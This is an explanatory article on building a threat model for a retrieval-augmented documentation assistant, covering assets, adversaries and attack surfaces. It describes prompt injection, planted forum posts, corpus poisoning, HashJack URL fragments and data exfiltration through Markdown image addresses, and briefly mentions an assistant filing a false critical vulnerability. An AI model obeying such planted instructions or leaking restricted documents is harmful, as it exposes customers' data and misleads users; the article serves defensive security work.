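# Building a threat model for a documentation assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation

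## How a documentation assistant works and what a threat model is

A documentation assistant answers questions about a product in ordinary language. It searches the product's documents, passes the relevant passages it finds to a large language model (a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next), and shows the user the model's answer, usually with links to the source pages. Software companies place these assistants on their documentation sites. Sumesh (2026) reports in *How we built a virtual filesystem for our Assistant* that the one run by Mintlify, a documentation host, handles more than 30,000 conversations a day.

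The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches passages relevant to a question and places them in the model's prompt before it answers. Without RAG, a model can draw only on its training data, so if a user asks about a setting that the company renamed last week, it may well give a fluent, confident and wrong reply. With RAG, the company can correct that by updating a document, without training the model again. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) notes that users can also check an answer against the passages it came from.

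Retrieval exposes the model to text from many authors, some of whom the company does not employ or even know. A threat model is an orderly account of what could go wrong as a result. Teams write one to decide what to fix first.

### One question through the pipeline

Much of the work happens before anyone asks a question. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) separates an offline indexing phase from the online phase that handles a query. Indexing starts from the corpus, the documents the assistant can search. A program collects these documents and cuts each one into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. An embedding model then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that similar texts have embeddings that lie close together. The stored passages and their embeddings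 make up the index, which the retriever searches.

The program repeats this job as the documents change. One example is the assistant on the website of Zephyr, an open-source operating system for small devices. According to the Zephyr Project's *Kapa.ai Documentation Assistant* page, the assistant takes in the main documentation once a day, the source code once an hour, and recent GitHub issues (bug reports and requests on the project's public code site) every five minutes. Since outsiders can file these issues, a stranger's words can become searchable within minutes of posting.

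Now suppose that a visitor to a software company's site types: "How long do you keep deleted backups?" The application runs the question through the same embedding model that processed the passages. The retriever then looks for the passages whose embeddings lie closest to that of the question and returns the best *k* of them, where *k* is a small number that the developer sets. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *u* and *v*:

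cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the question has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and three passages have the embeddings (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1). All four have length 1, so dividing by the lengths changes nothing. The passage at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, the one at (1, 0) scores 0.80, and the one at (0, 1) scores 0.60. With *k* = 2, the retriever returns the passages that scored 0.96 and 0.80. The score doesn't depend on who wrote a passage or whether it is true, so a customer's guess on a forum will outrank the official manual if its embedding is closer to the question's.

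The application next builds the prompt by combining the fetched passages and the question with the developer's system instructions, which tell the model what its job is, and descriptions of any tools the model may use. The parts of the prompt that the user does not see are called the hidden context. Space in the prompt is limited, so the application may have to shorten or omit passages. Palanisamy and colleagues regard this packing step as a neglected weakness, because the answer can change depending on the order of the passages, where the application cuts them off, and which passages displace others.

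*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence in notation. A retriever *R* takes the query *q* and the document collection *D* and returns a set of *k* documents, *D_q*. The application forms an augmented query *q′* = (*q*, *D_q*), and the model *G* produces the answer *y* = *G*(*q′*). Because *y* depends on all of *q′*, anyone whose text gets into *D_q* can influence the answer.

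When the retrieved passages are not enough, the model can call a tool. It writes a request in a fixed format, ordinary program code carries out the request, and the result goes back into the prompt. Some assistants use tools for the search itself. Sumesh describes how Mintlify's assistant got stuck when an answer was spread across several pages, or when the user needed exact syntax that was not in the top *k* passages. Mintlify therefore gave the model commands for searching and reading whole pages, an approach called agentic RAG. Other tools act outside the conversation. Practitioners interviewed for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025) mentioned RAG systems that create support tickets and generate reports.

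The last step takes place in the visitor's browser. Models commonly write their answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, links and images, and the page turns that notation into formatted text. The browser opens a link only when the visitor clicks on it, but it normally requests an image as soon as the answer appears. Displaying an answer can therefore send a message to another computer, at whatever address the answer gives for the image.

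### Instructions and data in one stream

The company sees the system instructions, the visitor's question and a forum post as different things, but the model receives them as one continuous sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that developers of modern models divide this sequence with role tags, which label a stretch of text as system instructions, user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning. The tags also indicate how much authority the text has. System instructions should take priority over the user's message, and the model should treat tool output as information rather than as commands.

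Older kinds of software enforce such a ranking mechanically. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares language models with databases. For years attackers typed database commands into web forms, and careless programs ran them. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the user's input to the database separately from the command, so that the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. David C argues that language models offer no equivalent, because underneath they only predict the next token. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practices that fall short of a hard security boundary.

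Ye and colleagues measured how much role tags affect the role a model internally assigns to text. They wrapped identical web text in different role tags and trained simple classifiers to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the text never varied, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. The researchers then applied a classifier to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the classifier gave the model's own reasoning passages an 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all the tags removed and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in user tags, so the style of the text had more influence than its tag. This was one conversation in one model, but the paper reports the same pattern in several others.

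Prompt injection exploits this weakness and comes in two forms. In direct prompt injection, the user's query contains instructions that make the model depart from what its developer intended. For example, a visitor tells the documentation assistant to forget about software and write a limerick, and it does.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads on behalf of someone else. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line of text in a CV that tells the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. The candidate never had access to the recruiter's system, and the recruiter did nothing unusual. This makes indirect injection awkward for a documentation assistant, because the person who asks the question may be innocent, and someone else may have planted the instruction weeks earlier.

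### The example assistant

The dangers differ so much between assistants that a threat model has to be built for a specific system. The example here is an assistant that a fictional software company runs on its website. Its corpus has four sources.

| Source | Who writes it | Who should be able to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Public product documentation | The company's technical writers | Everyone |
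| Customer forum posts | Customers | Everyone |
| Internal wiki | Staff | Staff |
| Support tickets | Customers, support staff and the assistant's own ticket tool | The customer concerned and support staff |

This kind of mixture is common. The *kapa.ai documentation* describes a commercial product that combines a company's documentation, support tickets, community forums and dozens of other kinds of source into one knowledge base.

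Anonymous visitors, customers and staff all use the example assistant. Whoever is asking, the retriever logs in to the index with the same service account, which can read all four sources. The question about deleted backups may therefore bring back a page of the manual, a forum post, a wiki note about a backup that failed last spring, and another customer's ticket. The only safeguard is a system instruction for the model to keep internal material out of its answers to outsiders.

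The company could have filtered the pages instead. Sumesh explains that Mintlify's assistant checks the user's session before the model starts work and removes every page the user may not open, so the model cannot refer to those pages. Unlike an instruction, which works only as long as the model follows it, this filter works the same way however someone words a question.

The example assistant has two tools, both available in every conversation. One fetches the content of a web address, for instance when a user pastes a link to an error report. The other opens a support ticket. These tools let many more people write text that the assistant may read. The fetching tool can bring in text from any public web page, and because the company indexes its tickets, what an anonymous visitor types may later be retrieved in someone else's conversation.

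Finally, the website renders the answers as Markdown, with links and images.

### What a threat model is for

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, defines the activity as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about its security and privacy. It reduces the work to four questions: what the system is, how it could fail, how the team will respond, and whether the result is good enough. The example assistant's pipeline and specification answer the first question, and most of the difficulty lies in the second and third.

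Ranking matters because more can go wrong than an ordinary team can deal with at once. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) draws on 43 publications to catalogue 38 attacks, 12 weaknesses, 41 risks and 72 countermeasures for RAG systems. The *Threat modeling* guide from OWASP, a software security non-profit, includes prioritising as well as identifying in its definition. A team without a threat model tends to set its priorities by accident. *Threat Modeling*, from the consultancy Shostack + Associates, contrasts working on the systems that matter most with reacting to whatever the latest penetration test (a commissioned attempt to break in) found.

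An asset is something whose secrecy, correctness or availability the assistant's owner or users want to protect. The text of the support tickets is an asset because it should stay secret. The assistant's answers are also an asset because customers act on them and need them to be right.

An adversary is a person or group with a goal and a stated set of things they can read, write, ask or trigger. Those abilities determine which attacks are possible, so a threat model should describe an adversary as "a customer who can post on the forum and query the assistant, but cannot see the wiki" rather than just "a hacker".

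An attack surface is a place where an adversary can put something into the system or get something out. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, similarly applies the term to points where an attacker can try to enter a system, cause an effect on it or extract data from it. The example assistant has four attack surfaces: the user query, the retrieved document, the tool calls and the rendered output. Nouyep and colleagues divide RAG systems more finely, into eleven modules with eight surfaces, some of which exist only in systems that search images or keep a memory of past conversations.

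A trust boundary is a line in the system across which data passes between parties with different rights. The standard example is the border between the public internet and a private network. Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling* advises that a program may need to treat data that crosses such a line as untrusted, and to check it or block it. Nouyep and colleagues identify two essential boundaries in RAG. Outside documents cross the first when they enter the collection, where they may stay for a long time, and retrieved passages cross the second when they are added to the prompt. The second crossing is easy to overlook because it happens inside the company's own system and the company's own retriever supplies the passages. Yet a forum post that was harmless in storage can influence the model once it is in the prompt.

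A cell is a combination of one asset, one adversary and one entry surface, such as "the secrecy of support tickets, an anonymous visitor, the user query" or "the correctness of answers, a customer with a forum account, the retrieved document". For each cell, the team considers whether this adversary could harm this asset by this route. Six assets, five adversaries and four surfaces make 120 cells, but the team can quickly rule out many of them as impossible or trivial. It then scores the rest. The method examined here multiplies impact (how much harm follows if the attack succeeds) by ease of attack (how little access, skill, money and repetition it needs), each on a scale of 1 to 5.

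### Four places to start

The column a team fills in first determines which cells of the table get an hour of thought and which get a glance. The order would make no difference if the team completed every cell fully, but in practice nobody gives them all equal care. The Threat Modeling Manifesto warns against focusing too narrowly on adversaries, assets or techniques, and it recommends using several representations of a system because no single one is ideal. Practitioners still have to start somewhere, and they have four competing views to choose from.

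- Starting from the assets, a team lists what the company and its users could lose, and works back from each item to the ways in which someone could steal, corrupt or block it.
- Starting from the attackers, it lists who can reach the assistant and with what means, much as Arzanipour and colleagues sort adversaries by their access to the system's internals and their prior knowledge of its data.
- Starting from the data flow, it draws the route that text takes and examines every crossing of a trust boundary, often with the help of a checklist such as STRIDE, a set of six threat categories from Microsoft.
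- Starting from failure, it assumes that the model will sooner or later obey the wrong text and asks what the model could then do, which is the approach that David C recommends when he calls for safeguards outside the model to constrain the system's actions.

The choice between them depends largely on how easily planted text works, how much queries reveal, and what a fooled model can reach. If a single forum post can reliably change an answer, the point where documents enter the index deserves attention before almost anything else. If any patient visitor can extract the assistant's hidden context, every reader of the website has to be treated as a serious adversary. A fooled model can do little worse than give a bad answer if it has no tools or private documents, but the example assistant has access to both.

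The remaining dispute is whether anyone can score ease of attack at all. In August 2026 OWASP published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks in language-model applications. Practitioners put prompt injection at the top for the third year running, although relatively few incidents had been recorded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). A team that scored ease by counting past incidents would rank prompt injection well below where those practitioners put it.

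## Starting from what can be lost: the assets

A support ticket's value to the customer who wrote it doesn't depend on how a thief might get it, so a team that starts from its assets can begin before working out how easy each attack is.

*Threat Modeling for AI*, by Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), argues for this approach to AI systems. It objects to the common practice of working from a catalogue of attacks such as MITRE's ATLAS, which describes the steps that attackers take against AI. A team using such a catalogue picks one attack and searches its product for a weakness that would allow each step. When someone publishes a new attack, the team has to search again. The catalogue is also never complete, because it can't include techniques that nobody has thought of yet.

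Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues reverse the order of work by having the team start with its assets and record what an adversary could do to each one. Separately, the team describes each known attack by the minimum the attacker needs, such as the ability to add text to the corpus. It then compares the two records, and an attack is in scope only if the product meets all of its requirements. The first record takes most of the effort, but the team can reuse it each time a new attack appears.

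The Intel researchers split the usual trio of secrecy, correctness and availability into nine narrower capabilities that an adversary may gain. One of them, "contribute", fits a documentation assistant especially well. It means adding material to an asset without being able to read the rest of it. Any customer with a forum account can do this to the example assistant's corpus. Even if someone publishes a better way to word a poisoned document next month, an attacker will still have to get the document into the corpus, and the team already knows that the forum allows it.

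The comparison can also rule out attacks. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of a backdoor in an image filter for advertisements. The attack fails unless the attacker can both slip doctored pictures into the filter's training data, so that the filter learns to pass anything with a certain hidden pattern, and later submit an advertisement with that pattern.

There is little evidence that starting from assets works better than the alternatives. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues apply the method to a corporate RAG system and conclude that its documents and index are well protected, but that clever prompts might get past the filter around the model. A team that started elsewhere might well have reached the same plausible conclusion. An earlier paper from the University of Zurich, *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024), describes a test in which participants used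 an asset-based tool to recreate a threat model that security experts had made for a healthcare platform. It reports that the tool was easy to use and helped to identify threats.

### Eight assets

When listing assets, it is easy to list equipment instead. Microsoft's *Security Briefs* warns against treating a web server as an asset, and reserves the term for things an attacker wants to read, tamper with or deny to their owner. The example company therefore leaves the retriever and the web server off its list of eight assets.

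| | Asset | Owner | Mainly at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Content of restricted documents | The company, and for tickets also the customer concerned | Secrecy |
| 2 | The fact that a document exists | As for the document itself | Secrecy |
| 3 | The index and its embeddings | The team that runs the assistant | Secrecy and correctness |
| 4 | Hidden context | The assistant's developers | Correctness, sometimes secrecy |
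| 5 | Credentials and the authority to use tools | The company's system administrators | Secrecy of the credentials, proper use of the authority |
| 6 | Users' questions and conversations | The users | Secrecy |
| 7 | Correctness of answers | The company | Correctness |
| 8 | Availability and budget | The company | Availability |

The developers often need an asset's owner to help them judge how serious its loss would be. The support manager knows what customers put in their tickets, and the people who write the wiki know which pages would do damage if they leaked.

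Restricted documents are the obvious asset. A ticket may contain a customer's name, error logs, network details and perhaps a password that somebody pasted in. Once an outsider has read it, the company can't undo the disclosure. The harm depends on the most sensitive ticket an outsider can reach, not the average one.

An outsider can also learn something without reading any documents. Suppose a visitor asks whether a certain bank has reported losing data, and the assistant replies that it can't discuss that bank's tickets. The visitor has learned that the bank is a customer and has filed tickets. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* describes a related danger in systems that several customers share, where an attacker may be able to infer things about other customers' documents even though everyone has to log in. This hardly matters for most documents, but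 the title of a wiki page about an unannounced takeover could be enough to reveal the secret.

The index is in effect a second copy of the corpus, and even its embeddings can reveal some of the text's content. Someone who can write to the index can change what the retriever finds without editing the original documents. If a customer has a ticket deleted, its passages must also be deleted from the index. Losing the index would be less serious, because the company could rebuild it from the documents.

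Hidden context attracts a lot of attention, partly because extracting a secret prompt looks like a real break-in. According to SC Media, OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover the prompt and to keep passwords and other secrets out of it. If the example company follows that advice, an attacker who extracts the system instructions mostly gets some guidance on tone, but also learns that the assistant has internal material and that only an instruction keeps it from outsiders, which helps in planning the next attempt. Tampering with the hidden context is worse than reading it, because tampering can change the answers. When restricted passages leak from the hidden context, the team should count the loss under restricted documents to avoid counting the same harm twice.

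Credentials are valuable because of what they give access to. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues distinguish assets that are valuable in themselves from those that protect or lead to something else, such as the key to an encrypted file. The password for the example assistant's service account is the second kind, since it gives access to all four document sources. An attacker can also misuse the assistant's credentials without stealing them, for example by getting it to open fifty false tickets. ETSI's European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) therefore requires companies to assess the risk of the permissions they give an AI system on other systems, and to grant only those it needs.

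Users' questions can be as revealing as documents. A customer who asks how to replace every access key at once has probably had a security breach. Staff may ask about an unannounced feature. The harm from a leak grows with the number of conversations the company keeps and how easily a reader can connect them to a person.

The harm from a wrong answer depends on what the user does next and whether anyone can undo it. A customer who gets the wrong command for restoring a database may run it and lose the database. The harm multiplies when many users ask the same question.

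The last asset is the ability to keep the service running at an affordable cost. An outage is a nuisance, because customers can still read the manual or write to support, but the bill may be a bigger worry. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes OWASP's warning that attackers can trigger very expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves. Limiting the number of requests is a weak defence when one request can cost far more than another, and the new list calls for spending caps and token-based limits. Because the example assistant serves anonymous visitors, the company cannot charge them for what they use.

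A company that trained its own model would add the model's parameters and training data, both of which Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues list as asset types. An asset list also needs occasional revision, because assets change, though more slowly than attacks. Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 edition widened the 2025 entry for leaked system prompts to cover tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and the rest of the hidden context.

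### Finding the assets a team forgets

People list the assets they value, but an attacker may want something else. After Russian hackers broke into US government networks through the software firm SolarWinds, reporters speculated about nuclear secrets, vaccine data and weapons designs. *The Asset Trap*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, suggests that the hackers may have wanted the keys that mail servers use to sign outgoing email, which would let them forge messages from officials that pass every authenticity check. The post presents this as a guess that could be wrong, but few organisations would have included those keys in their list of assets.

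Adam Shostack, who once helped Microsoft's product teams with their threat models, writes in his blog post *Assets, Again* that part of the trouble with assets is that people use the word for three different things: what they want to protect, what attackers want, and stepping stones to either. Brainstorming tends to produce only the first kind. Three questions about how the system runs bring out more.

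One asset is the information the service account can read. The team can find out what this includes by logging in as that account, because the specification records only the intended access. A search of the example company's wiki with the assistant's rights might turn up salary sheets attached to old pages, or the emergency passwords for the billing system, even though the company thinks of the wiki as a place for project notes. ETSI's standard calls for an inventory that includes the connections between assets, and that inventory should record connections such as the account's access to these files.

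The system's logs are another asset. ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions, and nobody can reconstruct an incident without a log. But if the example assistant logs its full prompts, each entry will contain the user's question, the retrieved passages and the results of any tool calls. The log then becomes another copy of material from the tickets and the wiki, and the engineers who can open it may not be allowed to read the originals. The company should also find out what data its model provider keeps.

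The team should also ask who acts on an answer, from the user to anyone who later receives it. A support agent may paste it into an email to a customer, who passes it on to a colleague. Through the ticket tool, it can reach still more people. Invicti describes a coding assistant that reports a nonexistent vulnerability and files it as critical, so an on-call engineer spends three hours looking for it. The engineer never spoke to the assistant and has no particular reason to doubt the ticket.

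### What a wrong answer cost Air Canada

The best-known example of a company paying for a chatbot's mistake involved no attacker. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, travellers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. But the words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept such requests after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied within days, but got no refund.

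Moffatt took the matter to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He found that Air Canada owed damages for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The airline had to pay C$650.88, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

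Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was on its website, and the chatbot had linked to it. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Most companies put source links under their documentation assistant's answers, but they should not count on those links to excuse a wrong answer.

The decision has limits as a guide. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* says the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Air Canada wanted to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether a well-written disclaimer would have helped.

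Even so, the case helps the example company think about its seventh asset. Suppose the company promises in its manual to keep deleted backups for 30 days, but the assistant tells a customer 90. The customer waits until day 60 and finds nothing left to restore. The customer's loss is the same whether the model misread the manual or somebody planted the figure in a forum post, though a tribunal might judge the company's care differently in each case.

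### Setting the impact

Since ease of attack has its own score, the team should set the impact as if the loss had already happened, and resist the urge to mark it down as unlikely. The example company could define its scale like this:

| Impact | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | Embarrassment, or a few hours of work for staff |
| 2 | Inconvenience or small costs for a few customers, which the company can put right |
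| 3 | One customer's confidential information has leaked, or the company faces a substantial bill |
| 4 | Several customers have suffered harm that nobody can undo |
| 5 | Confidential information of most customers has leaked, or the company's survival is in doubt |

If a visitor extracts the system instructions and posts them online, the impact is 1, because the instructions contain no secrets and the developers can rewrite them in an afternoon. The impact is 4 if the assistant gives the wrong retention period for backups to everyone who asks for a week, and several customers permanently lose data as a result. The leaked instructions would probably get more attention on social media, which is one reason to write down the scale before scoring anything.

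Both scores depend on the details. Invicti reports that OWASP rates exposed hidden context anywhere from informational to critical, depending on what it contains and what it allows an attacker to do next. If the instructions had included the service account's password, the loss would belong under credentials and be scored by the worst thing the account can reach. Here that is every customer's tickets, so the score would be 5. Wrong answers vary as much. A mistake about the colour of a button is a 1, and an assistant that answers only such questions has little to protect in this row. When one asset covers such different cases, it is better to split it than to settle on a 3.

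Incident data suggest that practitioners pay too little attention to the accuracy of answers. For its new edition, OWASP (2026) compared practitioners' opinions with a collection of recorded incidents. According to Invicti, the two differed most on misinformation. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom of the list, but it was near the top in the incident record. Incident counts measure how often something happens, though, and are a poor guide to its impact.

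### From a list of losses to a list of routes

The main complaint about starting from assets is that a team with a list of them still doesn't know what to do next. Shostack (2014), in *Should I Start Threat Modeling from Assets?*, writes that no direct line leads from assets to threats, and uses a retail bank to show why. The bank's most important asset is money, which moves only in the general ledger. But almost every system at the bank touches the ledger, including the website that shows balances, the card systems and the programs that calculate tax. A team that lists every way to reach the money ends up with a description of the bank's software, which it could have drawn directly with less work.

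Beginners may not even get that far. In *The Trouble with Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2007) recalls that Microsoft once taught its product teams a process that included listing assets. He asks what the assets of a graphics library would be, and says that a security expert might know but anyone else would come to "a screeching halt". A ready-made list like the one above makes it easier to start, but a team can also copy it without thinking.

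The example assistant has the same problem as the bank. "Content of restricted documents" is one row in the table, but a ticket could leak through a visitor's question, a planted forum post that gives the model instructions, a browser's request for an image whose address contains the ticket's text, or someone reading the logs. The row has the same impact score in each case and doesn't show which of these leaks are possible.

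Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues have a partial answer. Their method does more than list assets, since it also records what an adversary could do to each one and then checks which attacks that permits. They also recommend working from both assets and attacks. But to find out what an adversary could do, the team has to identify the relevant attack surfaces "through existing security analysis", which means somebody must already have studied how the system fits together. Shostack is right on this point, because the asset-first method relies on other analysis to find the routes to each asset.

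Starting from the assets gives a reason to care about one attack route more than another. Shostack advises starting from the software, but that advice is aimed at the people who build it, and he agrees that assets are a good way to connect a threat to its effect on the business. A manager deciding whether the ticket tool is worth its risk may do better to start from what the company could lose.

The number of routes can also be a reason to protect the asset itself. A permission filter like Mintlify's would keep the tickets out of anonymous visitors' conversations, even against tricks that nobody has invented yet. It would not help when support staff ask a question, because they are allowed to see the tickets, which would then be in the prompt, perhaps next to a planted forum post.

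The company can't protect correct answers with a similar access restriction, because it wants customers to write on its forum and wants the assistant to read what they write. Instead, it has to know who can write the text that the assistant reads and what they might want from the assistant.

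## Starting from the attacker: who can reach the assistant

Whether the support tickets are safe depends on who is trying to read them. If the example company installed a permission filter like Mintlify's, an anonymous visitor could not get the tickets by asking the assistant, but someone with the service account's password could still read them directly. People who start from the attacker argue that calling a system secure means nothing unless you specify against whom, because every defence stops attackers with some abilities and not others.

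Formal definitions of security have the adversary built in. Arzanipour and colleagues give one for whether a RAG system hides the fact that it holds a certain document, and they set it out as a game. A referee tosses a fair coin to decide whether to pick a document from inside the collection or from outside it. The adversary sends a query, reads the answer, learns which document the referee picked, and guesses how the coin fell. The system keeps its secret if

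|Pr[the guess is right] − ½| ≤ δ

where δ is negligibly small, so the answer leaves the adversary hardly better off than a blind guess. An adversary who is right 80% of the time exceeds a blind guess by 0.3, and the system has failed. The definition covers every adversary with a realistic amount of computing time, but anyone who tests a real system has to pick one, and the result may depend on the choice. A stranger might learn nothing from an answer that mentions a failed restore in March. A former support agent might recognise the ticket at once.

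### Four types of adversary and a missing ability

Arzanipour and colleagues cross an adversary's access to the system's internals with prior knowledge of its data, which gives four types.

| | No prior knowledge of the data | Some prior knowledge of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Can only send queries and read answers | Unaware Observer | Aware Observer |
| Can inspect the model, the retriever or the embeddings | Unaware Insider | Aware Insider |

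The Unaware Observer is the weakest attacker and the Aware Insider is the strongest. Which of the other two is more dangerous depends on the attacker's goal. The scheme suits attacks that extract information. Arzanipour and colleagues expect a typical attempt to make a RAG system reproduce its documents to come from an Observer of either type.

It fits a documentation assistant less well. Knowing part of the document collection counts as prior knowledge, so everyone who has read the example company's manual has some, and nearly every visitor is an Aware Observer. A customer with a forum account is also an Aware Observer, even though that customer, unlike an ordinary visitor, can post text that the assistant will later retrieve.

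The paper does define poisoning, but separately. The attacker adds a set of documents *D*_poi to the collection *D*, which makes *D′* = *D* ∪ *D*_poi, and succeeds if the retriever returns at least one of them for a chosen query *q\**:

*R*(*q\**, *D′*) ∩ *D*_poi ≠ ∅

None of the four types includes the ability to add text to the corpus, so the taxonomy leaves out the capability that poisoning depends on. An Aware Insider may be able to study every embedding and still have no way to add a document, while an Aware Observer with a forum account can add one in a minute. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that poisoning requires no access to the model's weights, only a way to get text into the knowledge base. By the paper's count, poisoning is also the most studied topic in RAG security, with 28.4% of the literature.

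### How NIST and MITRE describe attackers

NIST (2025) includes this power in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It lists four attacker capabilities for generative AI: sending queries, altering training data, altering the model, and "resource control", which means changing documents or web pages that the model reads while running. NIST names resource control as the capability behind indirect prompt injection. The example company doesn't train a model, so altering the model or its training data is mainly a concern about the company's supplier.

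NIST treats an attacker's goals and knowledge separately from their capabilities. An attacker may want to disrupt the service, make it produce output that suits them, obtain private information, or bypass the owner's restrictions on its use. Knowledge ranges from "black-box", where the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works, through "gray-box" to "white-box", where the attacker knows everything. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

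For a documentation assistant, resource control is too broad because it covers both the customer who posts on the forum and the administrator who can rewrite any passage in the index. NIST's list also has no entry for an attacker who gets someone else to click a link.

MITRE ATLAS (2026), the catalogue of attack steps that the Intel researchers criticised as a starting point, describes attacks in stages. Its 2026.07 release has 16 tactics, each a goal the attacker pursues at one stage, such as gaining access, stealing passwords or taking data out. The attacker learns about the target along the way, and one listed technique is to read the target organisation's technical blogs. A post like Sumesh's about the inside of Mintlify's assistant would be useful to such an attacker.

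An attacker's access can also grow during an attack. In October 2025, ATLAS added lateral movement, a tactic in which an attacker who has got into one system moves on to others. The entry lists vector databases, where RAG indexes are usually stored, as a possible target. ATLAS has also expanded its coverage of assistants with tools. The security company Zenity worked with MITRE to add 14 techniques and sub-techniques for AI agents, including one for manipulating the context that an agent's model reads.

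NIST's scheme is better for describing where an attacker starts, and ATLAS is better for working out what the attacker might do next. A threat model needs the starting position first, in enough detail to distinguish an attacker with a forum account from one with an administrator's password.

### A profile with five entries

The following profile borrows from both and adds what they lack. It has no entry for motive.

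- **Can query**: can ask the assistant questions and read its answers.
- **Can write to the corpus**: can get text into a source that the company indexes, or onto a page that the assistant fetches.
- **Can make a victim act**: can get another person to open a link, paste some text or ask a certain question.
- **Can reach the index or tools**: can change stored passages or operate a tool directly, without having to persuade the model.
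- **Knows the system**: knows more about its workings and contents than the public does.

Seven adversaries cover the example assistant.

| Adversary | Can query | Can write to the corpus | Can make a victim act | Can reach the index or tools | Knows the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous visitor | Yes | Through the ticket tool | No | No | No |
| Signed-in customer | Yes | Forum posts and tickets | Sometimes, through forum replies | No | Slightly |
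| Outside author of indexed text | Yes | When someone copies the text in | No | No | No |
| Sender of a crafted link | Yes | Only the linked page | Yes | No | No |
| Employee with limited rights | Yes | Wiki pages | Yes, colleagues | No | Fairly well |
| Insider or intruder who can write to the index | Yes | Yes, any passage | Seldom needs to | The index | Very well |
| Compromised supplier of a connector, tool or model | Yes | Depends on the product | Seldom needs to | Whatever the product touches | Its own part very well |

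Every row has the same entry in the first column because the assistant is open to the public. That column would matter more for an assistant that requires a login.

An anonymous visitor can ask the assistant questions and can also open tickets, which the company indexes, so the assistant may retrieve text that the visitor wrote. A team that thought of visitors only as readers would overlook this route. It would be easy to close if the company stopped indexing tickets opened by anonymous visitors. With eight assets, seven adversaries and four attack surfaces, the threat model has 224 cells, and this change would empty the eight that combine the anonymous visitor with the retrieved document.

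The signed-in customer doesn't need to contact anyone. A planted forum post takes effect when somebody asks the assistant about its subject. This is a zero-click attack, meaning that the victim does nothing beyond using the assistant normally.

An outside author whose text enters the corpus may never have heard of the company. For example, a customer might paste a stranger's error log into a ticket, or an employee might copy another firm's release notes into the wiki. Someone else can also take over a web page after the company has decided to trust it. NIST describes how an attacker can buy expired domains that appear in a list of training data and replace their content. The same attack would work on an old link in the manual if its domain had expired and a user asked the assistant to fetch the page.

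An attacker can send a customer a link to a page with hidden instructions and hope the customer asks the assistant to explain it. The instructions then run in the customer's conversation, with access to whatever the assistant can reach there. The address itself can also carry the instructions. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the threat researchers at Palo Alto Networks, mentions a technique called HashJack, which puts them after the # sign in the address of a legitimate site. Browsers don't send that part of an address to the website, so filters on the site's server can't check it. The example assistant would be exposed only if the page it runs on passed the full address to the model.

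The employee with limited rights may not need an attack. The system instruction protects internal material only from outsiders, so an engineer who isn't allowed to read tickets can ask the assistant for one.

If someone tampers with a passage in the index, a writer who checks the manual will find nothing wrong. The attacker could be a disgruntled administrator or an intruder using that administrator's password, and the profile is the same for both.

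A supplier is an adversary only if it is dishonest or has been compromised. NIST lists third-party models, data and plugins among the dependencies that AI adds to the ordinary software supply chain. The connector that copies tickets into the index reads every ticket. The company that hosts the model receives every prompt, including the wiki passages.

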